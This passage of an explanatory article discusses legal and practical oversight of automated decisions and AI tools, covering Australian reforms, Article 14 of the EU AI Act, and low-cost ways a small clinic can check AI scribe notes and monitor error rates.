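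The government has been slow to develop general rules for automated decisions. It accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, at least in principle, including a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In July 2026 it assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reported that the government still had no date for a draft in early November, although public consultation had ended in January 2025.

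The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. iTnews reported that only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and none published its policies on automation. People who don't know that a computer made a decision can't ask for a human to check it.

A government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, introduced in 2026, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which involve discretion or judgement. Santow and Sacher want the bill to state more clearly which decisions are safe to automate, with effective oversight and review. By contrast, a private member's bill introduced the same year by the independent MP Kate Chaney would require human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, along with a fast right to review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The House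 of Representatives was still considering Chaney's bill in early November.

Assessors in aged care may have the judgement to spot a wrong result but lack the power to change it. GPs have that power, but it is unclear whether they have the time and information to use it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse a result. The maker must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

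That last duty may achieve little by itself, given how poorly warnings worked in Lyell's experiment. But these duties fall on the maker, whereas Australian guidance mostly tells clinicians to watch for automation bias themselves. A maker can hide a suggestion until the doctor has entered her own, so she doesn't have to try not to look at it.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The law doesn't require a second reviewer for most other high-risk outputs, including medical ones.

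None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month. The Act does not bind an Australian practice that only buys software, but vendors that also sell in Europe may build the same controls into their Australian products.

### What could work in a small clinic

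The court rules are the easiest to adapt because they cost almost nothing. A practice can list what its doctors must confirm before saving a note, such as every medicine, dose and allergy, the diagnosis and the follow-up plan. This would go further than criterion F11, which calls only for documented processes that support oversight. A doctor could also refer to the list if anyone later asked how she had checked a note.

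A GP can verify a dose suggested by a chatbot by looking it up, much as a lawyer checks a cited case. The nearest equivalent for an AI scribe's note is checking it against the recording of the consultation. If the vendor keeps the recording until the GP signs the note, she can replay the relevant part when she doubts a line, although longer storage increases the privacy risk.

A bank's model inventory also works at a small scale. For a clinic, it could be one page listing each AI tool, its version, what it does, who is responsible for it, when someone last tested it and what staff will do if it stops working. It should include AI features inside ordinary clinical software, since an update may have added them without the practice choosing them.

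Continuous monitoring is also possible on a small scale. Suppose a practice checks 20 notes each month, at three minutes a note, and calls the vendor if it finds two or more serious errors. If 2% of notes usually contain a serious error, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 6% of months. If an update raised the rate to 10%, the practice would have a 61% chance of noticing in the first month and an 85% chance within two. Most practices can spare an hour a month, and the results stay current, unlike those of a single audit before purchase.

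Independent checking is harder to arrange. The doctor who chose the scribe has a stake in the result, so someone else should do the checking, but in a solo practice there may be nobody else. Two practices with the same scribe could exchange drafts from acted consultations, which contain no patient data, and mark each other's. A university, health service or government body would still have to do the full validation of a skin cancer tool or risk equation.

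The two-pilot system depends on a second professional. In general practice, the pharmacist and the patient can partly fill that role. The pharmacist sees the prescription and can question a daily dose of methotrexate. Pilots repeat air traffic instructions aloud so that the controller can correct them, and a GP could likewise read the medicines in the scribe's draft back to the patient: "So you've stopped the perindopril, and you're not taking anything else?" This takes perhaps 20 seconds and might reveal a medicine that nobody had recorded. It is untested as a check on scribes, and it won't work well if the patient is unsure what she takes.

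Practices could also borrow from simulator training by testing their reviewers. A practice manager could write six fictional drafts, each with a script of the consultation and one planted error, and ask five doctors to review them all. That gives 30 chances to catch a mistake. If the doctors catch 20, their detection rate is 67%, with an imprecise 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 83%. Doctors also probably read more carefully when they know it is a test. But the practice would have a measurement of how well its own GPs check drafts instead of a guess, and the test would take each doctor perhaps half an hour.

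Incident reporting works in aviation because a national body collects reports from many airlines and can see patterns that no single crew would notice. A clinic can keep its own log of AI errors and promise not to punish staff who add to it, but finding national patterns would take a shared scheme that covers AI scribes whether or not the TGA regards them as devices. The scheme would also need enough legal protection that a GP who reports her own near miss is not worse off for it.
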